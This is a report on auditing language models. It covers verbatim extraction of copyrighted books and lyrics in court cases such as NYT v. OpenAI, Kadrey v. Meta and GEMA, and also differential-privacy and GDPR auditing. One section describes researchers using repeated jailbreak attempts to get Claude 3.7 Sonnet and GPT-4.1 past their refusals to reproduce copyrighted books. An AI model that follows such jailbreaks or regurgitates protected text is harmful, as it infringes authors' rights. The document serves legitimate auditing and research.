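The New York Times presented long passages of reproduced text as evidence when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reprints an example from the complaint in which GPT-4's output matches hundreds of words of a Times investigation into New York's taxi industry, with a few scattered differences.

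Such a match is stronger evidence than a membership score because it is very unlikely to happen by chance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model that has never seen a passage still gives each correct token a 50% chance, which would be very high for literary prose. It would get the next 50 tokens, or about 38 words, exactly right about once in a quadrillion attempts. An outsider can't measure the false positive rate of a membership test, but the rate for a long verbatim match is so low that a rough estimate is enough.

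Reproducing a book's wording is better evidence that a model trained on its text than knowing facts about the story. A model can learn Harry Potter's name from Wikipedia, but it can learn the wording of a page only from a text that contains that wording. That text might be a pirated copy, a licensed excerpt or a long quotation in a review, so a verbatim match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not where the developer got it.

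Reproducing a passage is evidence that a model trained on a particular text only if the passage is long and its wording unusual. A model can produce a copyright notice or a Bible verse without having trained on the particular book where an auditor found it. The auditor also has to make sure that the service didn't look the text up, since ChatGPT, for example, can search the web while it answers.

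The prompt must not supply the text either. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who mocked the Times's evidence by comparing ChatGPT to a toothpick. He wrote that if you measure a toothpick in exactly the right way and convert the result into English, you can find the day's lead article in it. But the person measuring the toothpick supplies all the information. Cowen's objection would be fair if the prompt contained most of an article, but it fails when a one-sentence prompt produces several pages.

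### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann define four terms for lawyers, who often use them loosely. A model has memorized a training text if someone could recover a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Extraction means that a user intentionally gets the model to output such a copy. Regurgitation means that the model outputs one, whatever the user intended. If a student asks for help with an essay and receives three paragraphs of a newspaper article, that is regurgitation but not extraction. Reconstruction, the broadest term, covers any way of recovering the copy, including methods that bypass the model's ordinary output.

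By these definitions, memorization happens during training, and a prompt only reveals it. Extracting a text therefore proves that the model was trained on it and memorized it. Failing to extract a text doesn't rule out either one, because models don't memorize everything they train on and may have memorized passages that nobody has managed to extract.

The distinction between memorization and regurgitation also helps in judging a company's safeguards. In a brief to a federal court in New York, OpenAI (2026) says it removes duplicate passages from its training data, adjusts training to discourage memorization, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filters their output. The first two safeguards reduce memorization. The other two mainly prevent regurgitation, so the text may still be in the model. The filter checks output against passages that OpenAI had found in its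 own tests to be more susceptible to regurgitation.

### Two hundred books in open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run this "open-weight" model and read the exact probability of each token, so researchers don't have to generate text thousands of times and count the matches. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used this access to test 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used. The researchers picked half at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

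They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they took 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = Pr(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token 100 | tokens 1–99).

If p is 50%, the model will produce the exact continuation in about half of its attempts. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. Even to reach that threshold, the model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87% across fifty consecutive tokens.

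To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the same procedure on books the models could not have memorized. One check used four books published in 2025, after Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models. In one of them, a novel, the only extractable passages were the copyright notice and popular quotations. The most likely of the other sequences, of which there were about 62,000, had a probability of roughly one in ten quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. The unreliable membership benchmarks also used later books as their comparison group, but this gap is far too wide for changes in style or topic to explain. The other check used Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it reproduced from a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates were famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

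On average, the models had memorized little. For Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages were extractable. But the amount memorized varied enormously between books. The table gives the share of each book's text that falls within at least one continuation the model would generate with the stated probability or higher.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
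|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

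The results for most of the 200 books resemble those for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. The exceptions tend to be very popular books. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Memorization also varies by developer. At the 0.1% threshold, the same model had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4% and 6%. Newer Llama models had usually memorized more than older ones of the same size.

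These figures are lower bounds, since longer prompts can reveal more. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

Recovering a book in 50-token pieces requires already having the book, so it doesn't show that a reader without a copy could get it from the model. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* in one continuous run from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with six tokens from its first line. The model generated everything after that except the chapter headings. Its output was nearly identical to the 304-page original, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The prompt can't have supplied the text, as in Cowen's toothpick example, because six tokens can't contain a novel. The researchers stress that this case is extreme and doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

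An auditor can therefore infer little about one book from evidence about another, even one by the same author. Cooper and colleagues conclude from this that class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many, are poorly suited to claims about memorization, because only some members of the class could show copying.

### Four commercial systems

Commercial chatbots are harder to test, since they usually hide their probabilities and have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four in August and September 2025, using thirteen books, eleven of them under US copyright. They gave each system a short opening from a book and asked it to continue. If the answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more, without supplying more of the book's text.

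Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after a jailbreak that relied on many repeated attempts. The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the right order. The best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results.

| System | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
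|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of four books, two of them under copyright. But most experiments recovered 10% of the book or less, and some systems never got past the opening. The researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, so the results don't show how much of a typical book the systems would reproduce.

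The researchers used different settings for each system and reported the run that recovered the most, so the table doesn't rank the systems by how much they had memorized. GPT-4.1 scored only 4.0% because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and that score can't show whether it had memorized the rest.

None of the companies had given the researchers a list of its training data. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless argue that their results prove membership in that data, because nothing else plausibly explains how a model given a sentence or two can produce passages of 100 words or more, sometimes thousands. They claim this only for the text the models produced, and for whole books only in the case of the four that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost completely. An auditor with ordinary black-box access can therefore sometimes get the proof that a membership test can't provide.

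The researchers told the companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the method still worked on some of the systems.

### A negative result in court

*Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, shows that a failed attempt to extract a text from a model can reveal little about whether the model was trained on it. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Nobody needed a membership test, because the books were in datasets that Meta had downloaded and Meta did not dispute copying them. The case therefore provided an unplanned test of extraction on books known to have been in the training data.

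In Kadrey v. Meta, Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama models regurgitate their training text, and no model produced more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests from the Llama model that regurgitated the most, and testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Judge Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books or otherwise meaningfully access them.

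Cooper and colleagues tested several of the same authors' books, and their results mostly agree. They could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* from any of the models. With 50-token prompts, they extracted almost none of *M. Butterfly*, a play by David Henry Hwang, beyond the copyright notice. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the Coates book they also used to test Phi 4.

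The two findings about Coates's book can both be true. The experts' 50-token figure is the length of the longest continuous passage extracted, while Cooper and colleagues added up short passages across the book. A model that could complete any 50-token stretch of a book but always diverged from the text afterward would never exceed the experts' figure, even though it had memorized every page. Their sliding-window measure doesn't show whether a model would produce those passages in one continuous run. The researchers needed the separate *Harry Potter* experiment to show that.

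The two tests may also have used different versions of Llama. The judge credited Meta with successful "mitigations", meaning extra training to stop the models from outputting copyrighted text. Cooper and colleagues used versions that only continue a text and had not been trained as chatbots. If the experts tested models with the mitigations, they measured how well Meta had suppressed regurgitation, and their results are weaker evidence of how much the models had memorized.

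The lack of output nevertheless helped Meta under US copyright law. Its defense was fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the judge found that Llama was not a direct substitute for the books because it did not output a meaningful amount of them. This was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence he had, but he wrote that the ruling affected only these thirteen authors and that they had failed to develop the right record. The ruling can't support a general claim that Llama doesn't reproduce books, as the *Harry Potter* result shows.

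### Nine songs in Munich

A few months later, a German court reached a very different result based on much simpler tests. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in plain terms, for example by requesting the chorus of a named hit. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics, sometimes with small changes. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that comparing the output with the originals was enough to convince the court that the model had memorized the lyrics, even though the court did not know what data OpenAI had used.

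The court held that the model itself contained reproductions of the lyrics, and that its output reproduced them again. It ordered OpenAI to stop, to pay damages and to disclose how much it had used the songs and earned from them. It held OpenAI responsible for the output because OpenAI controlled the process. The court accepted that a company could lose that control if a user "provoked" the output, but not if the user had just asked for a song.

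The inference is sound, although song lyrics are much shorter than books. The prompts named the songs but didn't include the lyrics, so the lyrics had to come from somewhere else. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, which makes memorization more likely and the developer's source harder to identify, but GEMA didn't need to identify the source. The judgment of November 11, 2025 is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

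### The New York Times's evidence

OpenAI has disputed the Times's examples since early 2024. In its motion to dismiss the suit, it alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to exploit a bug with "deceptive prompts" that violated its terms of use. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), the Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false" and pointed to Exhibit J, the part of its complaint that contains the examples. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

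Asking to see the prompts is reasonable. The published examples began with one sentence to several paragraphs of text from the articles, and the evidence is stronger where the prompt included less of the article.

By then the court had also given the plaintiffs access to records of what ordinary users received, which auditors almost never get. OpenAI fought the demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations on privacy grounds, lost, and handed them over with identifying details removed. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced its filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

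In September 2026, both sides asked the court to decide the main questions without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which covers the news organizations, and its separate brief on the authors' books report several kinds of test. The numbers below are as OpenAI reports them, including those from the other side's experts.

| Test | News articles | Books |
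|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's search of 20 million user conversations | 24 verbatim matches | 14 verbatim or near-verbatim matches |
| OpenAI's prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | No matches in over 68,000 outputs | – |
| OpenAI's adversarial prompts | 2.3% of the text of 19 works, on average | – |
| Plaintiffs' attempts to force reproduction | Over 250 million prompts; parts of under 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those | Over 5.3 million prompts; longest passage 1,899 words |

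The conversation logs are good evidence that ordinary users rarely receive these works word for word. The plaintiffs' experts also found very low rates, with 31 cases in 108 million conversations for the books. That total matches the 20 million plus the 88 million, so it probably includes the logs from before the filter. If so, the filter alone doesn't explain the low rates. But a low rate can still produce many copies. OpenAI states that over a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation and the sample is typical, the rate for the news articles would amount to about 1,200 cases a week.

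The logs are much weaker evidence about what the models have memorized, because few people ask ChatGPT for old news articles and OpenAI trains it to refuse such requests. The forced tests are more informative. The 1,899-word passage from *A Game of Thrones* is very strong evidence that the model had memorized that part of the book, because it is too long to plausibly be chance, even though it is only 0.62% of the book, as OpenAI emphasizes. The low averages for news articles may likewise hide a few that the models had memorized almost completely, as the average for Books3 did.

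The plaintiffs' case rests on more than regurgitation. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that OpenAI encoded the plaintiff authors' word choice, turns of phrase and characters in its models to replace those authors. This claim goes well beyond memorization as Cooper and Grimmelmann define it, and an extraction test could neither confirm nor refute it. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the Times likewise argues that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its work at scale to build commercial substitutes.

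Who paid for a test has also become an issue. OpenAI recounts in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' lawyers cited a key study without disclosing that they had funded it. OpenAI objected, the court granted its motion in October 2026, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Judge Sidney Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside parties. Stein had not yet ruled on the September motions.

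### Which prompts count?

The law professor Matthew Sag filed one of those briefs, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), in support of neither side. He considers AI training highly transformative, meaning that it uses the works for a new purpose, and argues that courts should judge whether training is transformative by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". On that view, the 24 matches in 20 million conversations matter more than anything that 250 million expert prompts produced.

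Cooper and Grimmelmann object to treating memorization as something that adversarial users cause. If a model has memorized a newspaper article, the article is in the model whether the user is a subscriber or the newspaper's lawyer. They compare that view to treating a model as a neutral tool, like a video recorder, which copies whatever its user chooses. Training makes a model better at producing some texts than others, so it isn't neutral in this sense. They also argue that a model that has memorized a text is a "copy" of it in the sense used by US copyright law, though they take no position on whether such a copy is illegal.

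On the technical question, Cooper and Grimmelmann are right, and the number of attempts matters less than OpenAI suggests. Repeated attempts can produce a false match only if false matches have a real chance of occurring. If each prompt had a one in a quadrillion chance of producing a 50-token match by accident, 250 million prompts would have only about a one in four million chance of producing even one. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands to change the conclusion. The number of attempts does matter for judging how often users receive protected text, or how much effort it takes to get it.

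Courts may care most about how much effort it takes to extract a work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is "straightforward". The Munich court's emphasis on simple prompts fits this prediction. A finding that Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim* would also fit. Cases about books like *Beloved* would be much harder to decide, because most of its text was extractable only with long prompts taken from the book itself.

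The effort needed to extract a text may also determine who is responsible for the copy. Cooper and colleagues think that the case against a developer is stronger when a simple prompt produces the text. Someone who runs thousands of prompts to get one infringing output looks more like the person doing the copying, and should probably bear some of the responsibility. An auditor who runs many prompts to make a test thorough could therefore give the company an argument against it.

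The same few people wrote much of this research. Cooper co-wrote both book studies and both legal articles. Until December 2025, Cooper also worked at Microsoft, a defendant in the New York case. Lemley has represented Meta in the Kadrey case and Anthropic in another. They disclose these ties, and their findings help both sides, but it would be valuable for an unconnected group to replicate the work.

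Lemley and Cooper call the outcome they predict unsatisfying as policy. One difficulty is that a company could make extraction harder by adding a filter, without changing the model. The same parameters might then count as a copy of a novel when a developer publishes them for download, but not when another company offers access only through a chatbot with a filter that blocks the novel's text.

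## Can an attack show that a promise of differential privacy is false?

Some developers promise that their training satisfies differential privacy. Some auditors can check this promise by training models with and without a chosen record and counting how often an attack can tell the two groups apart. An author who tests a finished chatbot can't measure how often her test is wrong, because she can't retrain the model without her book.

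Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation produces. Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau have all used it. The standard method for machine learning is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, the developer caps every training example's influence on the model's parameters, then adds enough random noise to obscure any single example's influence. The developer can prove a privacy guarantee from the amount of noise and the number of steps.

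### The limit on a membership test

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be the training procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for rare failures, often one in 100,000.

Now suppose D contains the record and D′ doesn't, and let S be all the models that a membership test would flag. The probability on the left is then the test's true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false positive rate (FPR):

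TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

This limit holds for any test, however clever, and whatever else the attacker knows. Auditors turn it around to get a lower bound on epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If a developer claims ε = 1 with δ = 0, no test should have a true positive rate above e × 1%, or about 2.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. If an attack reaches 30% at that false positive rate, then ε is at least ln(30), or about 3.4, and the claim is false.

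But the measured rates are only estimates. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that an attack with one correct flag and no false ones has a measured false positive rate of zero, which would imply an infinite epsilon. Auditors therefore calculate the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate that are reasonably consistent with their counts. Suppose the 30% and 1% rates came from 100 models trained with the record and 100 without it. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as 21% and the false positive rate as high as 5.5%, so the auditor can conclude only that epsilon is at least about 1.4. That refutes a claim of 1 but not a claim of 2. With 1,000 models in each group and the same measured rates, the bound rises to about 2.7.

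### From a thousand training runs to one

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, applied this procedure to DP-SGD. They trained 500 models on an ordinary dataset and 500 on a copy in which they replaced one to eight records with specially designed ones. They then tested whether a model's outputs revealed which dataset it came from. They also had to train another 1,000 models to choose the test's threshold.

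The design of the inserted records made a large difference. For a model trained on shopping data with a proven epsilon of 4, ordinary membership inference showed only that epsilon was at least 0.04. The designed records raised this lower bound to 0.46. The cap on each example's influence weakens records that rely on changing the model a lot, so Jagielski and colleagues designed theirs to change it in a direction in which the ordinary data varied little.

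The number of models also limits what an audit can show. With 500 models in each group, even a perfect attack can't establish an ε above 4.54 at 99% confidence, so it couldn't refute a claim of ε = 8 even if the developer had added no noise. By the same calculation, refuting that claim would take a perfect attack and about 16,000 models in each group.

Nobody will train a large model thousands of times for an audit. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced the number to one by testing many records at once. They flip a coin for each test record, or canary, to decide whether to include it, and train the model on the result. They then guess which canaries were included, and may abstain when they are unsure. If δ = 0, the chance that a guess is right is at most

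e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

which is 73% for ε = 1. An auditor who makes 1,000 guesses should then get about 731 right at most, give or take chance. If she gets 800 right, the claim is almost certainly false, because the probability of doing so well under a true claim is less than one in a million. The guesses all concern the same model, so they aren't independent, but Steinke and colleagues proved that this calculation is still valid, with a correction when δ is above zero.

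The main audits need quite different kinds of access. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got much closer to the proven limit by also choosing the model's initial parameters. The last column of the table below shows the lower bound each audit established.

| Audit | Training runs | What the auditor controls | What the auditor sees | Proven ε | Measured ε |
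|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1,000, plus 1,000 to set the threshold | Some training records | The final model's outputs | 4 | 0.46 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Repeated | Some training records and the initial parameters | The final model | 10 | 7.21 |
| Steinke and colleagues, white-box | 1 | Artificial updates inserted during training | Every intermediate version of the model | 4 | 1.8 |

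The audits used different models and data, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The 7.21 figure comes from a sample of 1,000 handwritten digits, and the full dataset gave 6.48. Steinke and colleagues also tried a black-box version, in which the auditor can insert only real images and sees only the final model. Its bounds were weaker, and much weaker still when the model had a lot of other training data, as any commercial model would.

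Using a single run makes the audit less precise. In an idealized example where the true epsilon was 4.38, the best lower bound Steinke and colleagues could get was 2.675. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also notes that the method isn't tight for this kind of noise, even after careful tuning. An imprecise audit can miss a false claim. If a developer had advertised the model in the last row of the table as having an epsilon of 2, the audit would have found nothing wrong. The reported bounds are slightly too high, because Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and kept the best result, which they acknowledge reduces the stated 95% confidence.

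*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reduced the number of runs in another way. Unlike earlier audits, it used information about how the algorithm protects privacy to get tight estimates from a small number of models.

### Faults in published software

A proof of differential privacy applies to an algorithm on paper, but the code may implement that algorithm incorrectly. Tramèr and colleagues found a clear error of this kind in the published code for Backpropagation Clipping, a training method. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits, with an epsilon of just 0.21.

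To check this, Tramèr and colleagues mislabeled one image, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. Their attack flagged 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second as trained on the image. If the claim had been true, a test with that false positive rate could have flagged only about 220 in the first group. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, epsilon had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The attack missed 95% of the models trained on the image, so it would be of little use for spying on anyone, but it still disproved the claim. Tramèr and colleagues say that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics processor.

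The cause was an extra division by the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) in the code that calculated how much noise to add. The batch size was 4,096, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers confirmed the error and began correcting it, but the correct amount of noise makes the model much less accurate.

The original result had looked suspiciously good because it beat the previous state of the art by a factor of 30. For simple statistics, mathematicians can say when a combination of accuracy and privacy is impossible. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) considers an organization that publishes averages of d measurements over n people, scaled so that each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. If d is larger than n and the typical error is well below √d/n, an attacker who knows the population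 averages can very probably identify at least one participant, with a false positive rate of at most 1/(2n). This is true however the organization adds noise. With 1,000 people and a million measurements, √d/n is 1, so protecting the participants would require errors about as large as the differences between individuals. If the organization claimed strong privacy with much smaller errors, an auditor could reject the claim without running any code. The theorem is about averages and gives no such threshold for a neural network.

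Mistakes like the one in Backpropagation Clipping are common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), a survey of the field, lists many implementations with bugs, some of which broke the guarantee completely. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest search so far. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, they audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Eight of the libraries had at least one fault.

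| Library | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Cleaned the data to limit outliers, then used the uncleaned data |
| Synthcity | Could set the noise to zero and release the true value |
| Diffprivlib | Ignored the upper limit of the data when calculating noise for linear regression |
| MOSTLY AI | Spent the same privacy allowance twice but counted it once, so the true epsilon could be double |
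| Private-PGM | Underestimated how much one record could change a score |
| dpmm | Took the range of possible values from the private data |
| Opacus | Used the exact size of the dataset, which may itself be private |
| SmartNoise SQL | Left out a logarithm when adding up the privacy cost |

The total of 13 slightly overstates the harm. According to the paper, the SmartNoise SQL fault only made the library report weaker privacy than it could have, and the Opacus fault matters mainly for small datasets. But the researchers stopped at the first fault they found in each implementation, so there may be more. They found no faults in the parts of OpenDP, PipelineDP, JAX Privacy and Google's library that they tested.

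Their method is gray-box, because it requires the source code and a view of the program's intermediate steps. They run the program on one dataset and record the output of every function that adds noise. Then they run it on a dataset that differs in one record, with the same random numbers, and feed in the recorded outputs. Everything outside the noise functions should be identical, so any difference is a leak. They also check whether the inputs to each noise function differ by more than the program allows for. They found most of the faults through this comparison, which is closer to ordinary software testing than to an attack. For components they didn't trust, they also ran a statistical audit like those described above. Unlike a black-box attack, which can only show that a fault exists, the gray-box test shows where it is.

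### Why the auditor succeeds where the author fails

These audits use the same attacks that could not prove a company had trained on a particular novel, but here the auditor controls the experiment. By training models without the record, she samples directly from the null hypothesis and can measure the false positive rate, which Zhang and colleagues said an author can't know. If she trains only one model, she can still measure this rate by flipping a coin to decide whether to include each record. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a randomized controlled trial in medicine. Because chance alone decides which records are included, the included and excluded records don't differ systematically in age, topic or style.

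The auditor also has an easier claim to test than the author, who has to show that the developer used her particular book. Differential privacy is a promise about every possible record, so a single counterexample refutes it. The auditor can look for the record that leaves the strongest trace, or invent one. An invented record, such as a deliberately mislabeled image, can refute the promise even if it resembles no real person's data, though a developer could fairly object to using the result to estimate the risk to ordinary people. In a dispute about training data, a company could point to lookalikes that the test also flags, but that defense doesn't work here because the auditor compares models trained with and without the same record.

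### What a clean audit leaves open

An audit gives a lower bound on epsilon, so it can refute a claim but can't confirm one. If an attack on a model with a claimed epsilon of 1 shows only that epsilon is at least 0.3, the true value could still be 5. Tramèr and colleagues note that even if their mislabeled image had failed to expose the fault, the code might not have been private, since another record might have worked. Jagielski and colleagues call it hopeless to anticipate all future attacks, and compare auditing to codebreaking, which tests ciphers without proving them secure.

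A developer could therefore make a system look private by auditing it with a weak attack. In the shopping example, a developer who used only ordinary membership inference would have reported 0.04, less than a tenth of the result from the better attack on the same kind of model. A low number from an audit is weak evidence of privacy unless the attack has also come close to the proven limit on comparable systems.

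Access is the other obstacle. Anyone can audit open-source code, as these researchers did, but a fault in a library doesn't show that a particular company's model leaks data. To test the company's own training, the auditor has to take part in it. *Beyond Membership* (2025) explains that the auditor inserts canaries before training starts, even in what this field calls the black-box setting. A customer who can only query a finished model can't do that. Many models also come with no promise to test, because differential privacy reduces accuracy and is expensive to add to large training systems.

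Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues call the result an "accountability gap" and propose an audit that needs no training run. The auditor collects some items known to be in the training data and others known not to be, then runs a membership test on the finished model. As with the flawed benchmarks for membership inference, differences in age or topic between the two groups could make the test indicate a leak even in a program that ignores its data. To correct for this, the auditor estimates each item's propensity score, the probability that it is a member given only its features, and discounts guesses that the features alone would explain.

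In tests on the small language model GPT-2 and an image classifier, the corrected method still detected some leakage. But it works only if the two groups overlap enough and the auditor estimates the propensity scores well. If she overlooks a difference between the groups, the audit will count it as leakage. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) states that any audit of this kind needs assumptions about how the data is distributed. A company accused on this basis could dispute those assumptions, as it could with a membership test on a novel.

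A regulator that can intervene before training could avoid that dispute by requiring the company to decide by coin flip whether to include each test record. In the experiment by Steinke and colleagues, inserting 5,000 test records, called canaries, into a dataset of 50,000 images reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

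## Can attack tests show that a model holds no personal data?

In Europe, companies that train models on personal data have a legal reason to attack their own models. The GDPR governs information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a company can show that nobody could reasonably get personal data out of its model, it can use or sell the model without the GDPR's duties, such as informing the people concerned and letting them exercise their rights. The company usually runs the tests, and a data protection authority decides whether to accept the results.

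Here everyone agrees that the company trained on personal data. The main danger is missing a leak, whereas for the novelist who suspected a company of training on her book, it was making a false accusation. This company also knows what it trained on, so it can get the fair comparison group that she lacked.

### The European standard

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out the standard in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered that it does not always, because a model's parameters can retain information about people without containing readable records.

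For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant. So must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both must be insignificant "for any data subject", not just for most. The company also has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by itself or anyone else, which depend on factors such as cost, time, the technology available and what else an attacker might know. The 2023 attack that recovered over 10,000 memorized passages from ChatGPT for $200 would surely count as one of those means.

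Some models can't meet the standard at all, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice. For the rest, the EDPB tells authorities to look at how the company chose and cleaned its data, how it trained the model, and how it tested the result. Its examples of tests are:

- membership inference
- attribute inference, which uses the model to work out a missing detail about someone, such as their income
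- exfiltration, a broad term for taking data out of a system
- regurgitation of training data
- model inversion, which works backward from a model's responses to an approximation of its training data, such as a recognizable face
- reconstruction attacks

The EDPB adds that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

The opinion sets no number for "insignificant", and the same test result can allow far more leaks from one model than from another. Suppose a company makes 10,000 attempts to extract personal data and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such attempts would succeed. At that rate, an internal tool that receives 100 similar queries a day would leak data at most about once a month, while a public chatbot that receives a million could leak data up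 to 300 times a day. The EDPB accepts that authorities may require less testing of a model that only employees can use, though the company must also consider outsiders who might gain access to it.

According to the EDPB, if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the later use of the model, and the earlier violation shouldn't affect that use. This gives such a company an especially strong reason to want tests that find no personal data, so an authority should look closely at who chose the attacks and how hard they tried to make them succeed.

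### The French regulator's method

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, turned this standard into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A company that trains a model on personal data must always analyze whether the GDPR applies to the model. If it concludes that the GDPR doesn't apply, it must be able to show the CNIL its reasoning, which in most cases must include attack test results.

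To decide whether a model needs attack tests, the company first looks for signs that it may have memorized personal data.

| Indicator | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Names, faces, addresses or exact birth dates in the training data | Extracted data would identify someone |
| Rare or unusual records | Models tend to memorize them first |
| Duplicate records | Repetition encourages memorization |
| Many parameters for the amount of data | The model can learn individual records as well as general patterns |
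| Overfitting | The model has learned its training data too closely |
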